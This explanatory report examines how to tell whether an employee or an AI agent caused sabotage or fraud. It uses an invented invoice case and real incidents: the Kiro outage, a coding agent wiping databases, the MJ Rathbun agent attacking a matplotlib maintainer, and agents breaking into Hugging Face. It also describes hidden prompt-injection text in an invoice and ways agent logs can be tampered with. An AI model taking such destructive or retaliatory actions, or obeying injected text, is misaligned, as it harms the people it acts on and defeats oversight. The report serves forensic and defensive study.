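# Telling whether the employee or the AI agent is responsible for sabotage or fraud

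## What does it mean to say that the AI agent did it, and not the employee?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools such as a command line, an email account or a payment system. Companies give their staff agents that write code, answer customers, keep calendars and pay bills, and the agent often works under the employee's account. When a database is deleted or money is sent to a stranger, the employee can say that the agent did it, and the company may have no record that shows whether this is true.

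An employee who says "the AI agent did it" means that the agent acted without the employee directing it to. The statement is literally true even when the employee is guilty, because the agent did delete the data or send the money. A manager, an auditor or a court therefore has to find out why the agent acted as it did.

### How a workplace agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. An agent runs that program in a loop. The employee types a request, and the software around the model joins it to other text, such as the company's rules for the agent, notes from earlier sessions and the contents of files. This combined text is the model's context. The model then produces a tool call, which is a request for the software to take one action, such as opening a file or sending a payment. The software carries out the call and adds the result to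 the context, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes much the same sequence and notes that an agent may go back for more data several times within one task. By the end, the employee's request can be a single line among many pages that the employee has never seen.

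The employee usually supplies a goal and leaves the steps to the agent. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government security agencies, one way agents differ from earlier language models is that they pursue objectives the user has only partly specified.

An agent also needs access before it can act on anything. A post sponsored by the company QA on the website of the professional association ISACA describes the common arrangement in which the agent has the same permissions as the employee who uses it and can act without approval. Some users also switch on a setting that skips the requests for permission.

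### Four explanations for one payment

This report uses an invented case from here on. An accounts clerk asks an agent to clear the week's invoices. While doing so, the agent changes one supplier's bank details in the company's records and pays £84,000 into the new account. Some weeks later, the supplier rings to ask for its money. The payment log records both the change of bank details and the payment under the clerk's user name.

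The clerk may have wanted this to happen. In that case, a friend of the clerk opened the new account, and the day before the request, the clerk wrote in the agent's standing instructions (the files and stored memories it loads in every session) that this supplier had moved banks. The next day, the clerk asked the agent only to clear the invoices. This is employee direction, meaning that the employee deliberately brought about the harmful act, whether by an open order, a hint or a prior arrangement. In an example of a hint from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on all machines and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

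Or the clerk may have been careless. Wanting to get home, the clerk told the agent to make the supplier records match the invoices, and turned off the step at which a person approves each change. One invoice was an ordinary forgery with a fraudster's account number on it. The agent did as it was told, and the clerk had not thought through what the instruction might include. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who deploy them, lists the usual forms of carelessness: a goal that is too broad, a poor rule for when to stop, and tools that are set up wrongly. The careless person may be someone other than the clerk. In one Australian Signals Directorate scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and never reviews the permissions again. The same guidance advises companies to use agents only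 for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out letting one rewrite bank details and release £84,000 unsupervised.

A third possibility is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. For example, a fraudster might write at the foot of an invoice, in white letters on a white page, that the supplier's bank details are out of date and the record needs correcting before payment. The clerk looks at the invoice and sees nothing unusual. (The forged invoice in the careless version held a false number but no instruction to the agent.) *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that current defences try to impose this distinction from outside.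 The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a trusted helper whom an outsider can talk into misusing its powers. An expert quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness completely.

The agent may also have made a mistake. Suppose two suppliers have nearly the same name, and the agent entered one's account number as a correction to the other's record, then paid. Model error here means a harmful act by the agent that nobody's instruction called for, whatever went on inside the model. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers misreadings, invented facts, unwelcome shortcuts such as turning off security updates to keep a server running without a break, and cases where the agent pursues an aim of its own. A mistake and a hidden aim are very different problems for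 the company that built the model, and they are hard to tell apart. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on security risks from trusted people and trusted AI systems, warns that apparent deceit by a model can be an unintended product of ambiguous prompts and statistical prediction. The difference hardly matters for the clerk, who did not direct the act in either case.

In all four versions, the agent made the same two tool calls, with the same figures, under the same login. The payment system recorded those calls but could not record what led up to them. The bank may be able to say who holds the new account, and a friend of the clerk's would be stronger evidence against the clerk than another supplier would. But a careful thief would use an account with no visible link to himself, so the bank's answer would also be consistent with fraud by a stranger.

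More than one of these explanations can apply to the same incident. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, named ambiguous prompts, excessive permissions and poisoned inputs as possible sources of tool misuse by agents. One incident can easily involve all three. The hidden text in the invoice works only if someone has let the agent edit bank details, so carelessness tends to accompany another cause and seldom rules one out. A harder case is a clerk who writes the hidden text himself and sends in the invoice from a private address. An investigator would find a real prompt injection and could stop there, without discovering that the employee had used it to direct the agent.

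### Why the claim gives cover

Martin and Mercer define a human insider as a person whom an organisation has trusted with access to things it values, and who breaks that trust by using the access to do harm, or intending to. Insiders are well placed to do harm because they know the organisation and its security, and because the access they misuse is their own. They are also hard to catch, and RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* notes that the best of them may never be discovered. Before companies had agents, though, an investigator who found a false ledger entry could usually trace the login to one person. That person could say that a colleague had borrowed the password or that a finger had slipped, but had to make the explanation convincing. When an agent works through an employee's login, the company itself has given a second actor the use of that login. Martin and Mercer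 note that their definition also works for AI if one replaces "person" with "entity", so one employee's account may now have two insiders using it.

This gives the employee plausible deniability, meaning they can deny having caused the act because the evidence also fits an innocent explanation. An honest clerk who can't prove their innocence and a thief who is under no pressure to confess can both be in this position, so it doesn't show whether the employee is guilty.

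Much of the difficulty arises when the employee and the agent share a login. hoop.dev's *An agent changed production the audit log blamed a person* explains that the log records every action under the credential's owner, so nobody can later separate the person's actions from the agent's. hoop.dev sells a remedy, but the mechanism it describes is simple enough. Companies can avoid this problem. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, the manual for a monitoring product, describes a log that separates agent activity from human activity and links each of the agent's actions to the user who authorised it. Such a log would show whether the clerk typed in the new bank details by hand, but not which of the four explanations is correct, because in each of them the entry would show an agent acting with the clerk's authority. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the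 public how to tie an agent's actions to human authorisation in a way that nobody could later deny.

A vague request can also shift blame from the user to the AI system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 people a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. A second study varied the user's instruction, with a little over 50 people reading each version. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the system. When the user had asked only for money, it averaged 50 for the user and 74 for the system.

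So readers blame a user much less when the user names the goal but not the method. Applying this result to the clerk takes some care. The stories stated what the user and the system had each contributed, and the user who asked only for money had an innocent goal, whereas an investigator has to work out whether the clerk's goal was innocent. The readers were also volunteers from an online panel and had no case file. Still, the result suggests that an employee who wants a harmful act done has good reason to word the request vaguely and to expect people to interpret the vagueness in the employee's favour.

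An agent can also act differently when given the same prompt again. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, this is partly because models choose their output with an element of chance and partly because the context and surrounding systems change between runs. So if the company repeats the clerk's request and the agent pays the right account, that does not show that the clerk was lying. An honest clerk and a thief could both say that the agent went wrong only that once.

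All of this helps the thief mainly because agents are unreliable, and some of their failures have been severe. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent wiped out the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. An employee may instead blame prompt injection, in which hidden text misdirects the agent. Practitioners ranked it first among the security risks of language models for the third year running in OWASP's August 2026 list, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that recorded cases are still fairly few. It can certainly happen, but nobody can say with confidence how often it does, and undetected cases would not appear in the count.

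*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, concludes that, other things equal, every user will prefer that an AI's actions be hard to trace back to its user. That seems right for people who expect to be in the wrong, but a clerk who has done nothing wrong would want a record showing where the new account number came from.

### The two wrong verdicts

If the company excuses a guilty employee, it writes off the £84,000 and leaves a thief in the accounts department with the same access. Colleagues who guess the truth learn that blaming the agent works. The company may also spend months repairing an agent that worked correctly, or looking for an outside attacker who does not exist.

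The opposite mistake is to punish an innocent clerk, who loses a job and a reputation, and perhaps faces prosecution, over a payment the clerk neither wanted nor knew about. This also harms the company, because punishing the clerk leaves the cause in place. The fraudster's hidden text will work on the next clerk's agent, and an agent that confused two suppliers once may do it again. Staff who have seen a colleague wrongly punished also have good reason to keep quiet about their own agents' mistakes.

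Nobody seems to have counted how often either mistake occurs. The closest figure for the second comes from an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, which Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) describes. In the survey, 43 per cent of the employees said that they take the blame when AI goes wrong. That measures how people feel they are treated, and some of them may have deserved the blame. Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer whom the magazine interviewed, warns against equating blame with unfair discipline. She would have an employer treat AI like any other work tool and ask whether the employee had training, followed the policy, used judgement and checked the result. Those questions help to tell a careful clerk from a careless one, but they are less useful for identifying a clerk who planted the account number the day before and then followed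 the policy exactly.

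## How have such claims fared in court and in public so far?

South Korean courts heard the claim at least twice in 2025 and did not accept it either time. Asia Business Daily's *“AI Did It”... But It Was a Lie After All* describes a man tried for sending a victim 103 emails in 2023, some with screenshots of sexual videos. His lawyer said that an AI program on a mobile device appeared to have malfunctioned and sent them. Neither the lawyer nor the client could show what the program had done or how. In February 2025, a judge in Busan fined the man 5 million won.

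The other defendant was prosecuted over a murder threat on an anonymous online forum. His defence suggested that an AI might have written the comment at issue, and that the indictment therefore did not clearly identify a victim. The judge found this hard to accept, given the exchange of comments and how anonymous forums work. Because this argument was largely about the indictment, the case involving the emails is closer to that of the clerk and the £84,000.

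Two other men in the article made a similar-sounding claim, that AI had faked videos of them committing assault. One could not prove it and was fined 500,000 won. The other had attacked a police officer in a lift, and the officer's testimony helped convict him. A witness or a travel card record can help settle whether a recorded act happened. But nobody doubts that the clerk's payment took place, so a witness who saw the clerk at the desk that afternoon would add very little.

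Asia Business Daily reports that the email defence failed because nobody could say what the AI had done. A lawyer quoted in the paper concludes that courts will still want objective and scientific evidence. That is a sensible response to an idle excuse, but an honest person whose phone kept no log would also have had nothing to show. The word "lie" in the headline is therefore stronger than a failure of proof justifies.

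Neither defendant blamed an agent supplied by an employer. An employee who does so starts from a better position, because the company's records will usually confirm that it had an agent and that the employee used it. The man in Busan, by contrast, first had to persuade the judge that a program capable of sending the emails was present.

### The Trojan horse defence

Twenty years earlier, defendants in Britain had blamed malicious software, and some of them won. A Trojan horse, or Trojan, is a program that people install without knowing what it is, usually by opening an attachment or downloading a file. It can do damage itself or give a stranger control of the computer. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* covers the best-known of these cases, R v Caffrey, the first UK jury trial under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

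In September 2001, an attack from a home computer in Dorset slowed the web systems of the Port of Houston in Texas to a crawl. The computer belonged to Aaron Caffrey, who was 19 by the time of the verdict. *Teenage hacker cleared of crashing Houston's computer system* (Arthur, 2003) reports that the prosecution alleged he wanted revenge on a woman who had been rude about his American girlfriend in a chat room, and that he hit the port by mistake. Caffrey admitted that he belonged to a group of hackers called Allied Haxor Elite and that the attack came from his machine, but he said intruders had used a Trojan to launch it and had planted the evidence against him.

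A report of the judge's summing-up, reproduced by Packet Storm, mentions an attack script on Aaron Caffrey's computer with "coded by Aaron" in its title. The judge told the jurors to consider who had written it, and whether Caffrey or an intruder had started the attack. Forensic examiners had found attack tools on the machine but no trace of a Trojan. Caffrey replied that a Trojan could wipe itself, but the prosecution offered expert evidence that no such technology existed. The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reports that the jury took three hours to acquit him unanimously.

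English juries give no reasons, but the defence could plausibly have worked because Caffrey needed only to leave the jurors in reasonable doubt. The fact that no Trojan was found on his disk would have counted heavily against him if a real one was bound to leave traces. But he said that it had deleted itself, and the clean disk then fitted his story about as well as it fitted the prosecution's. Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, told The Register that he had hoped to show that an intruder would have left footprints, but found it very difficult to counter the simple argument that somebody else did it and ran away.

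In another case that year, the defence succeeded without a jury decision. Karl Schofield was charged with possessing child pornography after 14 images turned up on his computer. Prosecutors accepted expert testimony that a Trojan could have put them there, and the court cleared him in April 2003. Barrett feared that the Caffrey verdict would "open the floodgates" to such arguments, but the verdict may have been right, since nobody established who had sent the attack.

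The prosecution's reply was weak because it rested on a general statement about what software can do. Testing the defendant's particular story gives stronger evidence. If the defendant names a Trojan, the examiner can install it on a spare machine, see whether it can launch such an attack, and then look for what it leaves behind. The examiner can also look for traces of the person, such as earlier drafts of the attack script or private messages typed in the minutes before the attack. Caffrey's Trojan was "unspecified", so there was no program to test.

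Much the same approach applies to a clerk who blames hidden text in an invoice. If the company still has the invoice, an examiner can check it for the text. If the agent read the text on a web page that someone has since changed, the clerk is close to Caffrey's position, because the explanation also accounts for the missing evidence. The man in Busan could not point to a mechanism and lost, but the Post Office prosecutions show that an accused person in that position can be telling the truth and still be convicted.

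### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

Sub-postmasters run local branches for the British Post Office. From around 2000, Horizon, the accounting software the Post Office made them use, reported false shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for taking the supposedly missing money. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* puts the number of convictions at over 700. Those who blamed Horizon were right, but they could not prove it in any audit, investigation or court.

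The law had recently become less favourable to them. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party to prove that a computer was working properly before using a document from it as evidence. Parliament repealed the section, and courts in England and Wales have since presumed, under common law, that a computer was working properly at the time in question. Evidence can displace this presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute, once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it was working.

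A sub-postmaster could see only the shortfall on the screen. The Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon and did not disclose them. The defendant needed evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove anything, but the Post Office held that evidence. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had itself argued for the change in the law, in a response to a Law Commission consultation in 1999.

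Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In the litigation that followed, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The High Court ruled against the Post Office on Horizon's reliability in 2019, but the Court of Appeal did not begin to overturn large numbers of convictions until 2021, and Parliament did not pass an Act to quash convictions in bulk until 2024.

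The presumption remained in place after all of this. In January 2025 the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on whether to change it (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). On 9 September 2026, the ministry's page still described it as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that the ministry had not yet published its conclusions there.

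The government had some reason to hesitate. The Ministry of Justice's press release for the review, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, points out that a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents, and that having to prove every device worked would slow prosecutions. One possible compromise is to treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that a computer system generates itself. The ministry also blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, and a Post Office willing to hide bugs might also have vouched for the software. But it would have had to do so in case after case, and defence lawyers could have asked on what basis.

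How the presumption would apply to the clerk isn't obvious. The clerk does not dispute the payment log, which is accurate under all four explanations, so presuming that the payment system worked does the clerk no harm. The presumption could harm the clerk if an employer or a court extends it to the agent, and then reasons that a correctly working agent does only what its user asks. But an agent can obey hidden text in an invoice without malfunctioning in any ordinary sense, and its maker may find nothing to repair. The clerk would have to rebut the presumption with the agent's records, which the employer holds.

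Horizon also shows why a company might prefer to blame the person. While the Post Office treated the sub-postmasters as thieves, it could maintain that its accounting system worked. Accepting that they were honest meant admitting that the system in its branches was faulty and that it had prosecuted people on the strength of it. An employer who has just given agents to the whole accounts department faces a similar choice, on a smaller scale, when it investigates the clerk.

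### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In a recent dispute at Amazon, here too the company blamed a person while some of its own staff blamed the software, though nobody was accused of dishonesty. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the account that four people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times, which broke the story in February 2026. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, the set-up on which the service ran.

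Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. In a statement to CRN, the company called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

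The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. Amazon did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval. Amazon agreed that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The outage probably required both the excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment, and each side called a different one the cause. Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that does not show that an engineer would have chosen to.

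Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, unless the user has configured it otherwise. If that is right, either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had changed the setting. An engineer who read a request to delete a live system and agreed to it would bear much more blame than one who asked for a small repair and did not watch what Kiro did. Neither Amazon's rebuttal nor The Decoder's account of the newspaper report gives the wording of the engineer's request or shows which of these happened.

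AWS afterwards required a colleague to review access to live systems. Such reviews are a normal protection against user error, so the new requirement doesn't conflict with the claim of user error as much as The Decoder suggests. It does suggest that the user was working under a company procedure that was too loose.

A company that sells the agent benefits from the label "user error", which protects the product and puts the blame on an engineer whom the public cannot identify. "AI error" would have been better for the engineer, and perhaps for colleagues who disliked having to use the tool, although outsiders do not know the motives of the Financial Times's sources. One senior employee told the newspaper that AWS had already seen at least two such outages, which were small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

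Amazon's shopping website and app had a run of failures in early 2026. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal Amazon document had listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but an investigator who relied on the final version would not learn that anyone had suspected the AI.

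Nolan's main story is about an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who took responsibility instead of blaming the AI agent. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the software had misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the loss. The lost data was his own, so he had little to gain from blaming the agent. An employee with a job to protect might have described the same events differently, without saying anything untrue.

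### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, the public could investigate one of these claims for itself. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, partly because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's blog. Nobody knew who ran the agent. A few days later, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that either a person had told the agent to retaliate or the agent had done so unprompted.

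The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, mostly in messages of five to ten words such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally.

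AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the operator's denial, which includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The lines around it are all denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". An investigator who had only that sentence could take it for a confession.

The best forensic evidence came from GitHub, the website where the agent submitted its code. Shambaugh used its public records to plot the agent's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. The agent had also produced posts of around 1,000 words one after another, faster than a person could have researched and written them. The style of the posts differed from that of the operator's statement, which had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe.

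This is good evidence that software wrote and published the attack, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. The operator could have taken a few seconds to tell the agent to retaliate against anyone who rejected the code, and the agent could then have worked for the same 59 hours in the same style. Shambaugh accepts that someone might have given such an instruction at the start of the session. The operator could also have sent messages during it.

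Other facts are more direct evidence of whether a person was behind the attack. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. But the operator left it running for six days after the attack, stayed anonymous and had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one man's estimates, but as the victim he had little reason to favour the operator.

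The 75 per cent covers two possibilities, which differ in who wrote the agent's standing instructions. The operator published these instructions, a file called SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to "stand down" when it was right. If the operator wrote those lines, the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. But the software also lets an agent edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. If the agent added them, the attack comes closer to a model error. Shambaugh suspects that both wrote parts of the file, because some of the lines have human-looking spelling mistakes and others read like a model's prose. Before the operator appeared, he had asked for the file's history, which could have shown who added what.

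Blaming the agent worked well for the operator, who could apologise for an experiment that had gone wrong and stay anonymous. Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. A commenter on his blog disagreed, arguing that AI users benefit when people stop asking which harm was intended. The commenter's point is stronger for an employer, who would need to treat a clerk who ordered a theft very differently from one whose agent stole without being told to. The operator's full messages to the agent could have nearly settled who was responsible, but the operator released only a selection.

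## What do an agent's records show, and what do they leave out?

The operator in the matplotlib case chose which messages to publish, but an employer can usually take back the employee's computer and read the agent's files itself. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out what an examiner would find there. They studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can send emails, run commands and edit files. They knew of no earlier published forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

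Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire disk an examiner can copy at any moment. They carried out one action at a time, such as sending the agent a message or adding a calendar event, and copied the disk after each one. A program compared each copy with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's own activity, they opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had told the agent to do.

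This produced a catalogue of files that an examiner can look for on a real machine. It covers only what one version of OpenClaw writes to disk on one operating system. The developers were changing the software quickly at the time, so examiners should expect some differences in later versions.

### Five kinds of trace

If the clerk used OpenClaw to clear the invoices, the most useful file would be the session transcript, a running record of one conversation. It contains the clerk's messages, the agent's replies, and the agent's tool calls and their results. Each entry points back to an earlier one. Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence from this and the other files into five kinds: actions, communication, memory, configuration and reasoning.

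The agent's actions are the easiest part of the transcript to read. Each tool call is recorded with the tool's name and the exact values the agent supplied. The result appears in a later entry with the same identifier. An examiner would see the agent enter the new account number and then send £84,000 to it.

Communication records show who wrote to the agent, when, and through which channel. A Telegram message, for example, includes the sender's name, account number and the time. The examiner also has to work out what the clerk could see. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer, although the transcript on disk also contains the tool calls. A transcript entry recording the change of bank details therefore doesn't prove that the clerk knew about it.

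OpenClaw's memory is a set of plain text files. When a user says something like "remember this", the agent adds a note to a file for that day. Its instructions are to read the two most recent of these files at the start of each session. A note about a supplier's new bank, written the day before the payment, would normally be in the agent's context when it handled the invoice.

The configuration files list the model, the tools and the permissions, and include SOUL.md, the personality file that the matplotlib operator published. OpenClaw keeps older copies of its main settings file, so an examiner can compare them to find roughly when someone loosened a permission. The last kind of trace is reasoning, the text that the model wrote before acting, which may include the model's reasons for changing the account.

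### Tracing the payment back

An examiner would start with the tool call that changed the bank details and read backwards. Any reasoning just before the call may refer to a message from the clerk, a memory entry, a scheduled job or something the agent had worked out earlier. A scheduled job has its own run history, which shows that the agent started without a new request, but someone or something must have created the schedule.

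If the agent's reasoning refers to a note in memory, the examiner also has to trace where the note came from. If the clerk dictated it, the previous day's transcript will contain the request and the tool call that saved the note. If the agent wrote it after reading a forged letter, the letter will appear in the transcript shortly before the tool call. But if the clerk typed the note into the memory file with a text editor, the transcript will contain no record of it, because OpenClaw logs only the edits that the agent makes with its own tools.

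Gruber and Hilgert suggest placing each act on a four-step scale. The user may have directly instructed it ("Change this supplier's account to the following number"), the agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction ("make the supplier records match the invoices"), or the agent may have started it on its own. If the evidence does not support any of these, the act is indeterminate.

The scale measures the agent's autonomy, which is only loosely related to the clerk's guilt. If a dishonest clerk planted the note by hand and then asked the agent to clear the invoices, there would be no visible instruction to change anything, so the act could easily be placed in the second or third category. The act would be in the first category if an honest clerk believed a fraudster's letter and told the agent to update the account. The scale also has no obvious category for instructions hidden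 in an invoice, which come from neither the user nor the agent. A finding that the agent "started" the payment should therefore be accompanied by a separate finding on where the account number came from.

### Gaps and tampering

OpenClaw does not store the context it assembles for each call to the model. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it included, but the list may describe only the latest state. If the agent read or rewrote a file, an examiner can recover some earlier versions of it from the transcript. In a long session, OpenClaw also replaces older messages with a summary. The transcript marks where this happened, and after that point the model may have had only a shortened version of what the clerk wrote.

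The company's security software may help identify edits made by hand. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) recommends using the records of endpoint detection software, which many companies already run on staff computers to log which program started, opened a file or used the network. The consultancy considers these records independent because they don't come from the agent under investigation. If they show that a text editor saved the memory file at ten to six, a person probably made that edit by hand.

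Some agents can operate ordinary programs, so the program named in a record doesn't prove whether a person or the agent made a change. When Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, edits a document through Word, the endpoint record names Word. Security Risk Advisors therefore scores activity from 0 to 100 for signs of AI involvement. If an ordinary program changes a file that the agent touched shortly before in the same login session, the activity scores between 50 and 79 and is labeled "AI-mediated". A clerk who edited the memory file a few minutes after the agent used it could well score in that range too. The firm says the score is a matter of probability, but an investigator in a hurry might conclude from the label that the clerk was not responsible.

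The reasoning in the transcript is also incomplete. OpenClaw stores whatever the model's vendor sends. Gruber and Hilgert found that the vendors of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries of the reasoning, along with an encrypted version that the examiner cannot read. They thought the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash were comprehensive. However, even a full reasoning trace may not be truthful.

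The label "user" can mislead as well. OpenClaw can pass part of a job to a subagent, a temporary agent that works under the main one. In the subagent's transcript, the main agent's instructions appear under "user". An examiner who finds an order there to replace the supplier's account number could mistake it for the clerk's own words. To avoid this error, the examiner has to know to check the main agent's transcript, which should contain the call that created the subagent.

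Since all these files are on the clerk's computer, the clerk may be able to alter them. If the clerk deletes a conversation through OpenClaw, the software only renames the transcript and leaves it on disk. Cutting a few lines out of the transcript could do more damage, but OpenClaw also keeps a separate activity log that records the start and end of each tool call. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert have released a free tool that makes this comparison.

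The check works only if the company acts quickly, because OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. The supplier called some weeks after the payment, so the log would probably be gone. If the IT department restarted the agent to see what it would do, that might delete whatever was left. Even matching records would not prove much, because a careful person could edit both.

Some agents leave far fewer records. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier examination of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. The examiners had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls, partly because they had not looked for either and partly because AutoGen's developers had dropped its runtime logging.

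### Who holds the evidence

The clerk's computer holds only some of the evidence. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, the vendor that hosts the model can see each call to the model and the account that made it, but not what the agent then did on the user's machine or elsewhere. The people affected by the agent see only its actions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agents they were until the two investigations were connected.

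That paper is about finding an unknown account, but in this case we already know whose account the clerk used. The vendor's records matter here because they may still contain the input to each model call, which OpenClaw does not save. That input could show whether the new account number reached the model in the clerk's message, a memory note or an invoice. The vendor may not keep it for long, since Anthropic says its standard retention period for commercial customers is 30 days.

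In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue that an investigation should start from what the investigator can access. White-box access means having the model and its training data, as the vendor usually does. Grey-box access means having the records of how a company used the model, such as prompts, logs and tool calls. Black-box access means having only the inputs and outputs, so the investigator has to ask others for anything more.

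They illustrate this with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The vendor traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm can rule out one suspect document as a sufficient cause and show that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator experiments on a substitute model and confirms a harmful pattern, but can't tell whether the fault was in the model or in what it had read. By then the vendor has updated the real model. There is still no standard way to prove which version was running during an incident, so an investigator who tests the model later may be testing a different version.

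Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to collect first. The model's working memory disappears first. The assembled context goes next, and is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. The trained model and its training data last longest, but the vendor normally holds them. They conclude that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get.

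This is convincing for a poisoned model, the cause they chose for their example, but less so for the clerk. Nothing inside the model could show who typed a note into a memory file. The best evidence of that is on the clerk's computer and in the company's security records, so the company may be better placed than the vendor. (They call their procedure a first scaffold and have not tested it on a set of real investigations.) The clerk may be in the worst position, since a suspended clerk hands in the laptop and then depends on the employer for every record, much as the sub-postmasters depended on the Post Office.

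### What reaches the company's audit log

A company whose staff use a commercial agent may not need the employee's laptop to get every record, because vendors let business customers retrieve some records centrally. Which records are available varies a good deal between products and depends on settings that have to be chosen before the incident.

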